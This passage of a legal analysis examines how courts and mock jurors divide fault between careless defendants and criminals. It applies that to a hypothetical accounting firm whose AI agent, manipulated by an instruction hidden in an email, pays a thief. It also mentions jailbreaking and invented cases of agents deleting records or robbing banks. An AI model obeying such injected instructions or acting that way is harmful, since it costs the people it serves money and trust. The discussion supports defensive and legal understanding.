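Figueroa kept the split in *Steering Committee v Port Auth* (2007), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. He pointed out that another appeal court had put 50% of the fault on a landlord who failed to evict a tenant with a criminal past, so there was no fixed limit of 20%. He also thought the carelessness in the subway cases was different, because a clerk had fallen asleep and a driver had gone too fast, whereas the Port Authority had known for years about the danger and how to reduce it, and had chosen not to act. In his view, jurors could treat this "deliberate decision to disregard the known threat" as the major factor in the bombing.

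The evidence on causation was also strong. One of the Port Authority's own employees testified that, the day after the bombing, members of the Office of Special Planning had said that closing the garage would have prevented it. The Port Authority's experts, however, testified that determined terrorists would have forged documents or killed a guard to get in.

In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J.* (2008), the New York Appellate Division upheld the verdict. As Bublick explains, the judges stressed that the negligence came from deliberate decisions by senior managers and that the bombing largely resulted from it. They added that the percentages did not measure "comparative reprehensibility", so the verdict did not mean that the Port Authority was twice as wicked as the terrorists. Bublick also notes that criminal courts had given the convicted bombers prison terms longer than a lifetime, while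 nobody at the Port Authority went to prison. A civil jury could therefore concentrate on who should have protected the victims.

This defense of the result is sensible but not entirely satisfying. Under Section 8, jurors must consider intent, and most people would expect a mass murderer's intent to dominate. If the percentages instead measure responsibility for prevention, the judge needs to explain that clearly to jurors rather than simply ask them to divide "fault."

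In 2011 New York's highest court reversed the finding of liability. It held that governmental immunity protected the Port Authority, according to a later decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. The court based its ruling on the Port Authority's public role and on a concern that liability would discourage public bodies from investigating threats. It did not reject the 68/32 split as such. Private deployers do not have governmental immunity, but because the best-known verdict against a defendant with detailed knowledge of a weakness was reversed, a claimant's lawyer can cite only the lower courts' reasoning.

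### The motel keycard

In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, which the Indiana Supreme Court decided in 2013, the jury had gone to the opposite extreme. In October 2005, Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli in his room at an Indianapolis motel. About a month earlier, the motel's owner, Abu Rahmatullah, had hired Pryor as a maintenance man and given him a master keycard without asking about his criminal history. Pryor was a convicted felon on probation, with a warrant out for his arrest. He walked off the job after two days, and Rahmatullah neither took back the card nor deactivated it.

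Rahmatullah knew the motel was dangerous. Armed robbers had struck there four times in less than four years, including twice in the six months before the murder. Yet outside doors often stood open at night, some locks did not work, and nobody watched the security cameras. The jury found Rahmatullah negligent but assigned him only 2% of the fault, with 97% to Pryor and 1% to Santelli. Rahmatullah therefore owed $41,400 of the $2,070,000 in damages.

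The trial judge ordered a new trial on the percentages alone. Indiana judges can act as a "thirteenth juror" and weigh the evidence themselves when they think a verdict goes against it. The judge listed the owner's failures at length and concluded that his 2% share was too low. He suspected that the jurors had confused who caused the death with how to divide fault. The only support for blaming Santelli was the suggestion that he might have opened his door to the killer, and nobody had seen what happened. The state's Supreme Court upheld the order.

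Santelli's estate argued that the jury should not have divided fault with Pryor at all, or that the motel should at least be liable for Pryor's share under § 14. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected both arguments because of the state's Comparative Fault Act. Since 1995 the Act has defined fault to include intentional conduct, and the court had already held that the Act abolished joint and several liability in the cases it covers. The Act also prevents one wrongdoer from recovering contribution from another, and the judges thought it would be incongruous to make the motel liable for Pryor's share without allowing it to claim the money back from him. Under this reasoning, courts in states with different statutes could still apply § 14.

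The judges allow an Indiana jury to find that a business's role in causing a crime outweighs the criminal's intent, so a murderer need not always receive most of the fault. They cited *Paragon Family Restaurant v. Bartolini* (2003), in which they had upheld a verdict that put more fault on a bar than on the people who beat up a customer in its car park. The jurors could have reasoned that the attack would never have happened if the bar had kept an attacker out or stepped in.

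### The missing conviction record

*Holcombe v. United States* followed the murder of 26 people, including an unborn child in the official count, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. The gunman, Devin Kelley, had served in the US Air Force, and a 2012 conviction for domestic violence barred him from buying guns. The Air Force never entered the conviction in the national database that gun shops use for background checks, and Kelley bought his rifle from a shop.

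In July 2021, federal judge Xavier Rodriguez found the government 60% responsible and Kelley 40%, as Goins-Phillips reported in *Judge Rules Air Force Responsible for 2017 Texas Church Shooting* (2021). There was no jury because judges alone decide claims against the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

Rodriguez put great weight on what the government knew. He found that it knew more than anyone else, including Kelley's parents and partners, about the violence Kelley had threatened and was capable of, according to Insurance Journal (2021). There had been reports of threats to commit a mass shooting, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Air Force Held Partly Liable for 2017 Texas Mass Shooting*. The government argued that a background check would not have stopped Kelley, but Rodriguez found that proper reporting would probably have deterred him, according to Coffee or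 Die. The government began an appeal but agreed to settle in 2023, so no higher court ruled on the percentages.

Unlike the Port Authority, the Air Force does not seem to have considered a precaution and rejected it. Its main failure was poor record-keeping, which seems more like the subway clerk's falling asleep. Yet it received most of the fault, so a defendant can receive a majority share without having deliberately run a risk.

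The Air Force also knew about a particular man, whereas AI deployers usually know about a weakness but not who will exploit it, so their position is closer to the Port Authority's. An exception would be a company that had repeatedly flagged an account for trying to jailbreak its agent and left the account active.

### Florida and Georgia

Legislatures in two states have recently made it easier for property owners to shift fault to criminals. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which followed a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that careless owners could not reduce their liability by pointing to a crime that was a foreseeable result of their carelessness. Florida's legislature reversed this rule for property cases in 2023. If a criminal injures someone who is lawfully on a property and the victim sues the owner or operator, the jury must now consider the fault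 of everyone who contributed to the injury, including the criminal. The law also gives owners of apartment buildings a presumption against liability if they take precautions listed in the statute, such as installing cameras, lighting and deadbolts, and meet requirements for security assessments and staff training.

Georgia went further in a 2025 statute. An owner is liable for a stranger's crime only if the owner had particular grounds to expect it, such as a specific warning that a crime was imminent or knowledge of similar crimes on or near the property. Such knowledge is therefore required for liability and may also increase the owner's share. If the owner is liable, the jury must divide fault between the owner and the criminal, and the statute presumes a division unreasonable if the criminals receive less in total than the careless parties. The World Trade Center and *Holcombe* splits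 would both be presumed unreasonable. A detailed internal warning might help the claimants rebut that presumption, but courts have had little time to interpret the statute.

Neither statute is about AI, and neither appears to cover an accounting firm whose agent pays a thief, since nobody was injured on the firm's property. This could hurt the firm in Florida, where the 2023 change applies to property cases. The client could argue that the rule from *Merrill Crossings* still governs all other cases and that the firm may not shift any fault to the thief. No court seems to have decided this question for a manipulated AI system.

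### Why the percentages vary so much

In *Graves*, the Utah Supreme Court cited three more divisions of fault to show that juries are willing to assign a large share to a careless party. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix*, an emergency operator gave a domestic violence call too low a priority, and the caller's former boyfriend killed her. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter*, a California bar failed to protect a customer from an attack. The third was *Bartolini*, the Indiana bar case. The table lists them with the cases above in which someone assigned percentages.

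| Case | Careless party | Careless party's share | Criminal's share | What happened to the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Santelli* | Motel owner | 2% | 97% | Judge ordered a new trial on the percentages |
| *Brandon* | County sheriff's department | 14% | 85% | State law did not allow the comparison |
| *Weidenfeller* | Bar | 20% | 75% | Upheld |
| *Holcombe* | US Air Force | 60% | 40% | Settled during the appeal |
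| World Trade Center | Port Authority | 68% | 32% | Upheld in 2008, liability reversed in 2011 |
| *Hutcherson* | City's emergency operator | 75% | 25% | Upheld |
| *Roseboro* | Subway operator | 80% | 20% | Appeal court would accept only 20% for the operator |
| *Bartolini* | Bar | 80% | 20% | Upheld |

Knowledge explains some of this spread. The two decisions that discuss it most fully, *Holcombe* and the World Trade Center case, put most of the fault on the defendant, and in both the judge gave knowledge as a main reason. But Rahmatullah knew about the robberies and had given a master keycard to the man who later committed the murder, and the jury still assigned him only 2% of the fault. The subway clerk in *Roseboro* was asleep and did not know about the attack, yet the jury assigned his employer 80%.

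The strength of the causal link may explain part of the difference. Closing the garage would very probably have kept the van out, and Port Authority staff had said so. In *Santelli*, nobody proved how Pryor got into the room, and no evidence showed that he had used the keycard. Jurors may have doubted that better security would have saved the victim, even though they found that the owner's negligence contributed to his death. A deployer would be much closer to the Port Authority's position if its records showed the exact route of an attack and a test in which a simple precaution blocked it.

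Jurors may also choose a percentage because of how it affects the award. In the World Trade Center trial, the claimants' lawyer implored the jury to put at least 51% of the fault on the Port Authority. Under New York law, a defendant with more than half the fault may have to pay the whole award. The Port Authority complained that this was an improper appeal to sympathy. The verdict doesn't show how much the appeal mattered, but the jury's figure of 68% may partly reflect a wish to see the victims paid. In Indiana, by contrast, the motel would pay only its own percentage whatever the jury decided.

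Judges then change the percentages in different directions. New York's appeal courts cut a careless subway operator's share because the attackers were so much more culpable, while an Indiana judge rejected a split because the criminal's share was too high. These judges did not apply a common scale, so their results do not measure the same thing.

The World Trade Center, *Santelli* and *Holcombe* decisions are also a poor guide to what usually happens. They are well known partly because their facts were terrible and their percentages surprising. Many claims settle before anyone assigns a percentage, and an ordinary verdict that neither side appeals may never appear in a law report, so even a much longer list of appeals would be biased towards disputed results. All three cases concerned killings rather than theft of money, and none of the three splits survived as a final judgment that other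 courts must follow. The average of 2%, 60% and 68%, about 43%, would be useless to the accounting firm as a forecast. The firm's lawyer could reasonably say that a detailed warning makes a larger share more likely, but not by how much.

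## How do jurors divide blame when an AI system is involved?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a company's knowledge by giving many people the same story and changing one detail at a time, which reported verdicts don't allow. Several teams have run such experiments on AI systems and cyber attacks. The results show a good deal about how people treat the AI system itself, but much less about how jurors would treat a deployer that had ignored a warning.

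### Blaming the AI system

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to act as a juror in two of four invented cases. In every case, a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the company that had deployed a generative AI system and the person who had used it. In one case, a man damaged his kidneys after following an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the others, a chatbot reproduced parts of an unpublished novel, an agent deleted an online shop's records, and a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.

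Participants first learned a simplified version of negligence law. They then divided fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Next, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. Finally, the researchers explained how the percentages would determine who paid, and participants divided the fault once more.

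The second division is closest to a real trial, where the verdict form does not list the AI system. A juror who blames the AI has to assign that blame elsewhere.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of them. They did this most often when the system had plainly helped cause the harm. About 40% blamed it for reproducing the novel and 37% for deleting the records, compared with 16% in the kidnapping case and 10% in the diet case.

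Participants disagreed about how independent the AI system was. One gave the agent that deleted the records 65% of the fault and did not blame the company separately, because the company was not directly involved in the deletion. Another reasoned that the agent could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Lawyers for a deployer and a victim would probably make similar arguments.

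It is hard to predict who will blame a machine. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), people who thought machines can be blamed gave the AI system about as much blame as they gave its developer and user. But Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault people assigned to the AI system and how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel.

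### Where the AI system's share went

Three participants who judged the case of the novel began with identical percentages, but then redistributed the AI system's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant P167, second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant P099, second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
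| Participant P033, second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

P167 gave all of the AI system's 15% to the deployer. P099 divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The deployer had 40 of the remaining 85 points, so its share rose to about 47%.

P033 added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's. The deployer's share fell from 40% to 30%, even though there was now one fewer party to blame. In a state with several liability, the deployer would owe $55,000 on P167's figures but $30,000 on P033's. The novel's author could recover at most $75,000 from the two defendants together, instead of $90,000.

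Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. If the deployer should take over all of the AI system's fault, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, as P099's figures did, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The proportional method does not work for two answers that had given the AI system all the fault.)

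The 27% figure is safer because the 73% figure depends on a claim about what the law should be, namely that a deployer should be responsible for its AI system much as an employer is for an employee. Even the lower figure may include some ordinary changes of mind, since no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list. The 26 answers are also only about 7% of all the answers that passed the checks. A deployer might benefit if some jurors believe its agent acted independently, but the results do not suggest that most jurors would excuse the deployer for that reason.

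The participants were not typical jurors either. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Nobody heard lawyers argue or discussed the case with other jurors.

### The fake kidnapping

Of the four cases, the kidnapping case is the closest to an attack by an outsider. A fan of a TikTok influencer made fake recordings in which she cried that kidnappers had taken her. He made one with the company's AI tool and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software, then shared them all on a fan forum. An anonymous scammer downloaded the recordings and played one to the influencer's husband, who sent $100,000 without calling his wife. The police found neither the scammer nor the money.

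Two groups judged this case. In the one for which Nguyen and colleagues report the count, 44 of 52 participants (85%) gave the company no fault in the second division. But the company had no causal role in the facts of the case. The police could not tell which recording the scammer had played, and the researchers told participants that nothing linked the AI-made one to the call. The result mainly shows that people follow the evidence on causation, even when the defendant is a company that could presumably pay. This fits earlier research by Valerie Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite. Hans found no support for the simple theory that jurors hold companies liable because they have money, although jurors did expect more care from companies than from individuals.

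The case offers little evidence about the accounting firm. Nobody manipulated the AI tool, and the company had no warning of a weakness in it. Participants also could not assign fault to the scammer, so they never had to divide it between a careless company and a thief. In all four cases, the wrongs by the people on the verdict form were unintentional.

### Juries near a threshold

Under some rules, payment changes sharply once someone's share of the blame passes about half. Jurors who know the rule could choose their percentages to get the result they want, and the claimants' lawyer in the World Trade Center case hoped they would.

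In the last part of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether learning about a threshold changes how people divide blame. They taught some participants a rule with a threshold and others only rules without one, and an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned about it. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds without participants knowing about them. Across all the rules, the researchers estimate that learning about a threshold made a result on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6 points.

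One participant who crossed a liability threshold raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the figure at which the deployer would have to pay for the user as well. To justify the change, the participant assumed that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case materials never said. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's claim, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

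Real juries seem to respond more strongly to thresholds. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared 823 jury findings from US trials that ended in 2001 or 2005. Some came from states where victims more than 50% at fault recover nothing, and the rest from states where they still recover a reduced amount.

| Fault the jury gave the victim | States without the bar | States with the bar |
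|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% of findings | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Part of the difference must come from which cases reach trial, since victims who expect to get most of the blame have little reason to sue where the bar applies. But the bar should also discourage victims who expect to get about 50%, and Best and Donohue found more verdicts putting the victim's share at or just below 50% in states with the bar. They conclude that jurors lower the victim's percentage to avoid leaving the victim with nothing. That is persuasive, although the comparison is not an experiment and the two groups of states may differ in ways that the statistical controls missed.

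Best and Donohue also describe an earlier mock-juror experiment by Leibman, Bennett and Fetter. It found weak evidence that jurors who know about the bar assign less fault to victims. Those jurors also tended to award smaller damages, so the overall amounts hardly changed.

The online experiment may understate the effect of thresholds. Its participants had divided the fault twice before they learned the payment rule, and the researchers reminded them of their earlier answers. By contrast, most juries in Best and Donohue's sample probably knew the rule when they first chose a percentage.

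The accounting firm's client was not careless, so a rule barring careless victims from recovering damages would not matter. But a rule that made the firm pay the thief's share of the damages once the firm's own share of the blame passed half would matter a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a rule of this type has an effect of 6.8 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from −1.3 to 14.9, so the effect could be nil or quite large.

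### Attackers and companies that knew of a danger

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closer to testing how a company's knowledge affects blame. They told 81 people in the UK and US about a malicious user who instructed a widely available AI system to break into bank accounts, which it did. The company behind it had found in testing that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but released the system anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. On average, the user got 87.5, the company 77.8 and the AI system 49.2.

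People blamed the deliberate wrongdoer only about ten points more than the company. If the two ratings were scaled to total 100%, the user would bear 53% of the blame and the company 47%. By contrast, New York's appeal judges thought a careless subway operator should bear at most 20%. The comparison is crude because participants could rate both parties as highly blameworthy, whereas jurors must reduce one share to increase another. In a separate experiment by Carro and Lagnado with the same malicious user but no mention of the company, the user's blame was also about 87, so telling people about the company's conduct did not make them blame the user less.

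Another 78 people read a version in which the company had not done enough security testing. Its blame averaged 82.2, compared with 77.8 for the company that had ignored its test results, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet people thought the company that had ignored its results was much better able to foresee the harm (80.8 compared with 61.7). On these figures, people blame a company that knew of a danger no more than one that did not test enough.

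The similar averages don't establish that the company's knowledge of the weakness had no effect on blame, because Carro and Lagnado changed other details at the same time. In the version with too little testing, the user had only asked the AI system to make money quickly, and the system itself chose to rob the bank. With no human criminal in the story, participants may have put more of the blame on the company. In the version where the company knew of the weakness, that knowledge could have raised its blame while the criminal's presence lowered it, leaving the averages close together.

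Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that knowledge does matter. Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people hold the occupants of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expect occupants to foresee the consequences of using such a car, not because they think occupants control it. In *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan (2023) showed people a simulated journey in a self-driving car that ended in a cyber attack. Participants saw a security rating of 0.8, 3.3 or 4.8 stars out of five before the journey, and read afterwards that the company had responded well or badly. They seemed to blame the company less when its security and response were better. But only 54 people gave usable answers, spread over six versions of the experiment, and the researchers say it was too small for firm conclusions. A poor security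 rating is also much vaguer than a report of a specific flaw.

Work on ordinary data breaches is relevant too. Graves, Acquisti and Anderson (2014) ran an experiment on the shared responsibility of the breached organisation, and thought that why people hold such organisations responsible deserved more study.

Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party should have prevented the harm because of its role, a promise or a prior warning, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. The answers predicted fairly well who would get more fault. When two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of these reasons against it got at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if shares were shuffled at random. In the case of the deleted records, it was the victim who had ignored warnings, and one participant who gave him half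 the fault mentioned two unanswered emails about backups. But every participant read about those emails, so their effect on his share is unknown.

No published experiment appears to have varied only what an AI system's deployer knew before an outsider attacked the system. A useful experiment would keep the theft, the loss and the missing telephone call the same, and let participants assign fault to the thief. Some participants would read that the accounting firm had only seen a newspaper article about prompt injection, others that its supplier had warned it, and others that it had watched its own agent pay a false invoice in a test.

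### Hindsight bias

All these experiments on AI described harm or an attack that had already happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after something has happened, how predictable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested its effect on judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Others read the same evidence but learned that the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had followed. Of these, 57% thought the city had been negligent. Instructions meant to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

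Hindsight raises a juror's estimate of the probability of harm in the *Carroll Towing* formula. Suppose the accounting firm's expected loss was again $10,000 a year, from a true risk of 1%, but the precaution would have cost $40,000, so the firm was not careless to omit it. A juror who knows about the theft may feel that the risk must have been at least 5%. By that estimate, the expected loss was at least $50,000 and the firm was careless.

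Warnings can make jurors' hindsight bias worse. A large company may receive hundreds of security reports a year, but jurors will look most closely at the one that predicted the theft. If the firm wrote a realistic estimate of the risk before the theft, its lawyer could use it to counter that bias. But if the estimate was high and the firm did nothing, it could hardly argue that the danger looked obvious only afterwards.

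## Who pays when the attacker cannot be found or has no money?

The thief who took the client's million dollars is judgment-proof, meaning he can't pay a court award or can't be found and sued. Catching him might not help much, since he may have spent the money and liability insurance generally excludes deliberate wrongdoing. State law determines whether the client or the accounting firm bears the share of the loss that the jury assigns to him, and that rule can affect both of them more than the jury's percentages do.

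### How the payment rules work

Under several liability, the deployer pays only the part of the loss that matches its share of the fault, and the victim bears the attacker's unpaid share. Under joint and several liability, the deployer pays everything except the victim's share. Section 14 of the Restatement leads to the same amount where it applies, and the EU's rules on defective products also let a victim collect in full from any liable company.

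A compromise is to reallocate the attacker's share between the deployer and the victim in proportion to their own fault. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law of 1977 that few states adopted, used this method. The deployer then pays its own share plus part of the attacker's:

$$dL + aL \times \frac{d}{d+v} = \frac{dL}{d+v}$$

Suppose instead that the accounting firm's client was slightly careless because it ignored an automatic alert about the payment while the bank could still have stopped it. The jury gives the client 10% of the fault, the firm 30% and the thief 60%. Under reallocation, the firm and the client split the thief's 60 points three to one, so the firm takes 45 and the client 15. The firm ends up with 75% of the loss.

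The table compares this verdict with one in which the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the firm and 30% to the thief. The last row shows a hybrid rule, under which a defendant pays only its own share unless that share exceeds 50%.

| Payment rule | Amount the firm owes | Firm 30%, thief 60% | Firm 60%, thief 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | dL | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Reallocation | dL/(d + v) | $750,000 | about $857,000 |
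| Joint and several liability | (1 − v)L | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 50% threshold | dL up to 50%, (1 − v)L above it | $300,000 | $900,000 |

On the first verdict, the firm pays three times as much under joint and several liability as under several liability, although the jury's findings are the same. Jurors would have to raise the firm's share of fault from 30% to 90% to produce that increase under several liability. The client bears $700,000 of the loss under several liability and $100,000 under joint and several liability.

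The payment rule also determines how much more the firm pays because it knew of the weakness. Suppose evidence of a detailed warning leads the jury to assign the firm 60% of the fault instead of 30%. The firm then pays an extra $300,000 under several liability and an extra $600,000 under the threshold rule. Under joint and several liability it pays nothing extra, because it already owed everything except the client's share. Under that rule, the warning matters only if the client needs it to prove that the firm was careless.

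If the client is blameless, reallocation gives the same result as joint and several liability, because only the firm is left to pay the thief's share.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care should be jointly and severally liable. They hope this would protect victims when jurors shift an AI system's blame to other people. It would protect victims when jurors blame a user who cannot pay, but not when jurors blame the victim, because victims still bear their own share under joint and several liability. No court has adopted the proposal as a general rule.

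### The 50% threshold

Under the threshold rule, with the client's share fixed at 10%, a firm with 50% of the fault owes $500,000 and a firm with 51% owes $900,000. A firm that expects a verdict near the threshold therefore has a strong reason to settle, particularly if the client's lawyers have found a damaging email about the risk.

Sebok (2008), in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade*, explains that under such rules an innocent victim may collect full damages from the defendant in court only if that defendant was worse than the absent wrongdoers. This makes reasonable sense with one defendant and one attacker. It works less well with more parties, since a deployer with 45% of the fault could be the worst of five wrongdoers and still pay only its own share.

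### New York and Texas

New York starts from joint and several liability but limits it for some defendants in personal injury claims. Under § 1601 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules (New York State Senate, *Limited liability of persons jointly liable*, 2014), a defendant with 50% or less of the total liability pays only its own share of the non-economic loss, mainly pain and suffering. It can still owe all of the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages.

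The Port Authority's 68% share in the World Trade Center case was too large for the limit to apply, so it faced 100% of the damages. Sebok calculates that if the damages were $100 million, half of them non-economic, and the jury had put only a third of the fault on the Port Authority, it would have owed about $67 million. That is the full $50 million of economic loss plus a third of the other $50 million.

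The limit does not help the accounting firm. Nobody suffered a personal injury and the client's loss is entirely economic, so in New York the firm would owe $900,000 whether the jury gave it 30% or 60% of the fault. The limit could help a pharmacy if a hacker manipulated its AI agent into sending a patient the wrong medicine. If the patient was blameless and had $200,000 of economic loss and $800,000 of non-economic loss, the pharmacy would owe $440,000 with 30% of the fault and the full $1,000,000 with 60%.

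But the limit may not protect the pharmacy if nobody can find the hacker. Under § 1601, the court ignores an absent person's fault if the claimant proves that, even with due diligence, they could not bring that person before the court. The pharmacy is then the only wrongdoer left and owes the full amount.

The threshold is also ambiguous when the victim was careless. Dillon, in *The Extrapolation of Defendants' Liabilities Under CPLR Article 16*, imagines a stabbing outside a saloon for which the jury puts 50% of the fault on the saloon, 45% on the attackers and 5% on the victim. On its face, the statute seems to limit the saloon's liability. But if the comparison leaves out the victim's share, the saloon has 50 of the remaining 95 points, or 52.6%, which is over the threshold. On that reading, a deployer close to 50% could make its position worse by proving that the victim was slightly careless.

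Texas starts from several liability instead. Under chapter 33 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant pays only its own percentage unless that percentage is greater than 50, in which case it is jointly and severally liable for everything the claimant can recover. Juries must use whole numbers, so the threshold is effectively 51%. The chapter covers all tort claims, including claims for purely financial loss, so the accounting firm would owe the amounts in the last row of the table. The chapter does not list breach of contract claims, so the client might avoid the division of fault by suing the firm for breach of contract.

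In Texas, a defendant can ask the court to list a "responsible third party", someone the claimant has not sued, on the verdict form. The jury then assigns that person a percentage of responsibility, although the finding does not make the person liable to anyone. The third party can be an unknown criminal, who appears in the case as John Doe or Jane Doe. In that case, the defendant must allege, within 60 days of filing its original answer to the claim, that an unknown person's criminal act was a cause of the loss. It must also state every identifying characteristic it knows and plead enough facts to show a reasonable probability that the act was criminal.

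Texas courts can be strict about these conditions. Carroll's *Designating an Unknown Person as a Responsible Third Party* describes *In re Chitkara*, which the Dallas Court of Appeals decided in June 2024. The defendants had blamed the incident on someone outside the lawsuit but had not alleged a crime or described the person. The court held that the trial judge should not have let them designate the unknown person. It also refused to let them add the missing allegations later, because that would undermine the deadline.

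To meet the same conditions, the accounting firm would need to find out quickly which email carried the hidden instruction, what address it came from and which account received the money. A firm that does not keep records of what its agent reads could miss the deadline, and the thief would then be left off the verdict form. Because the rule requires a crime, the uncertainty about computer-crime law also matters more here than it does for superseding cause. A deployer could not use the rule against an anonymous jailbreaker who only extracted a chatbot's confidential instructions, for example, if that turned out not to be a crime.

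When the attacker cannot be identified, a deployer may have to pay more in a New York injury case, but need not in Texas if it acts in time.

### Recovering money from the other wrongdoers

A defendant who pays more than its share usually has a right of contribution, a claim to recover the excess from the other people liable. If the accounting firm has 30% of the fault and pays $900,000, it can claim $600,000 from the thief. If it has a 5% chance of finding him while he still has half that sum, the claim is worth $15,000 on average, before the cost of investigators and lawyers. Sebok notes that the Port Authority could not get contribution from the bombers.

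A contribution claim is worth more against another company than against the thief. Suppose a jury gives the thief 60% of the fault, the firm 20%, the model's developer 10% and the client 10%, in a state where both companies are jointly and severally liable. If the client collects all $900,000 from the firm, the firm can claim at least $100,000 from the developer for the developer's own share. If the court also divides the thief's share between the two companies in proportion to their fault, the developer owes $300,000, a third of the total the firm paid.

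A developer can escape such a claim in several ways. The firm generally has to show that the developer was itself liable to the client, and the economic loss rule may prevent that. In Texas, a defendant also has no right of contribution against anyone who has settled with the claimant. If the developer settled early for $50,000, the court would deduct that amount from the client's damages, and a firm with more than half the fault would owe the remaining $850,000 with nobody solvent to share it.

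### Contracts with AI suppliers

Companies can also decide in advance who will pay by agreeing to an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. In Texas, a contractual indemnity overrides Chapter 33 of the state code wherever the two conflict. Under § 1602, as printed in Justia's *2024 New York Laws* (2024), New York's limit on liability does not reduce a written indemnity that the parties agreed to before the accident and that covers the type of loss suffered.

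Indemnities in standard AI contracts mostly protect the developer. Suppose the accounting firm had built its agent on an OpenAI model. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI promises to cover customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, but it makes no similar promise about money lost to prompt injection. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to applications they have built. If the client sued both the firm and OpenAI, OpenAI could demand that the firm pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees.

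The agreement also limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. A firm that paid $30,000 in that period and owed its client $900,000 could recover no more than $30,000 from OpenAI, even if it proved a breach of contract. The limit does not apply to indemnities, so the firm's promise to indemnify OpenAI is uncapped. Gross negligence and wilful misconduct are also exempt from the limit, which gives the firm a reason to investigate what OpenAI knew. A developer that hid a specific, serious flaw from its customers would be more likely to lose the limit than one that published the general risk.

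OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, for transactions, and for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including appropriate limits and reviews. These terms help OpenAI in a dispute with the firm. They could also help the client, whose lawyer could cite them as evidence that OpenAI had told the firm to have someone review what the agent did.

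Anthropic's commercial terms likewise leave customers to decide whether the model's output is fit for their purpose and require them to indemnify Anthropic, according to the security newsletter secureagentics. Its author recently spoke to a chief executive who had wrongly assumed his company could recover losses from the developer if a model "went rogue". These are the developers' standard terms, so large customers may be able to negotiate better ones.

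These contract terms do not bind a victim who did not agree to them. The client can still sue the developer in tort, and if the firm goes bankrupt, the developer may have to pay the client without being able to recover the money under the firm's indemnity. Under the agreement, disputes between OpenAI and its customers go to private arbitration, so courts may publish few decisions about who should pay for manipulated agents, even if many companies argue over it.

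### Insurance for a manipulated agent

The accounting firm might have several insurance policies that could cover the theft, but insurers wrote many such policies before AI agents could make payments. In a description of its cyber insurance, Chubb distinguishes three kinds of theft: a criminal gets into the policyholder's computers to take money, tricks a bank into transferring the policyholder's money, or tricks an employee into transferring it. The thief in this case tricked software, so the firm would have to argue that emailing the agent counted as getting into the firm's computers or that the agent counted as an employee. Either argument could fail, depending on the policy's wording.

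*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unsettled whether prompt injection is "unauthorized access" to a computer system under a cyber policy. The paper compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken some visible position on 461 of the combinations. They advertised cover in 52.7% of these, excluded it in 19.7% and were unclear in 27.5%. The 52.7% probably overstates actual cover, because the paper counted marketing claims and did not check whether the contracts would pay.

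Leung and colleagues also examined agents that have access to private data, read material from strangers and can communicate with the outside world, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The accounting firm's agent has all three features. No insurance product in the study expressly covered or excluded the risk from this combination. They think a company should remove one of the features before it looks for insurance.

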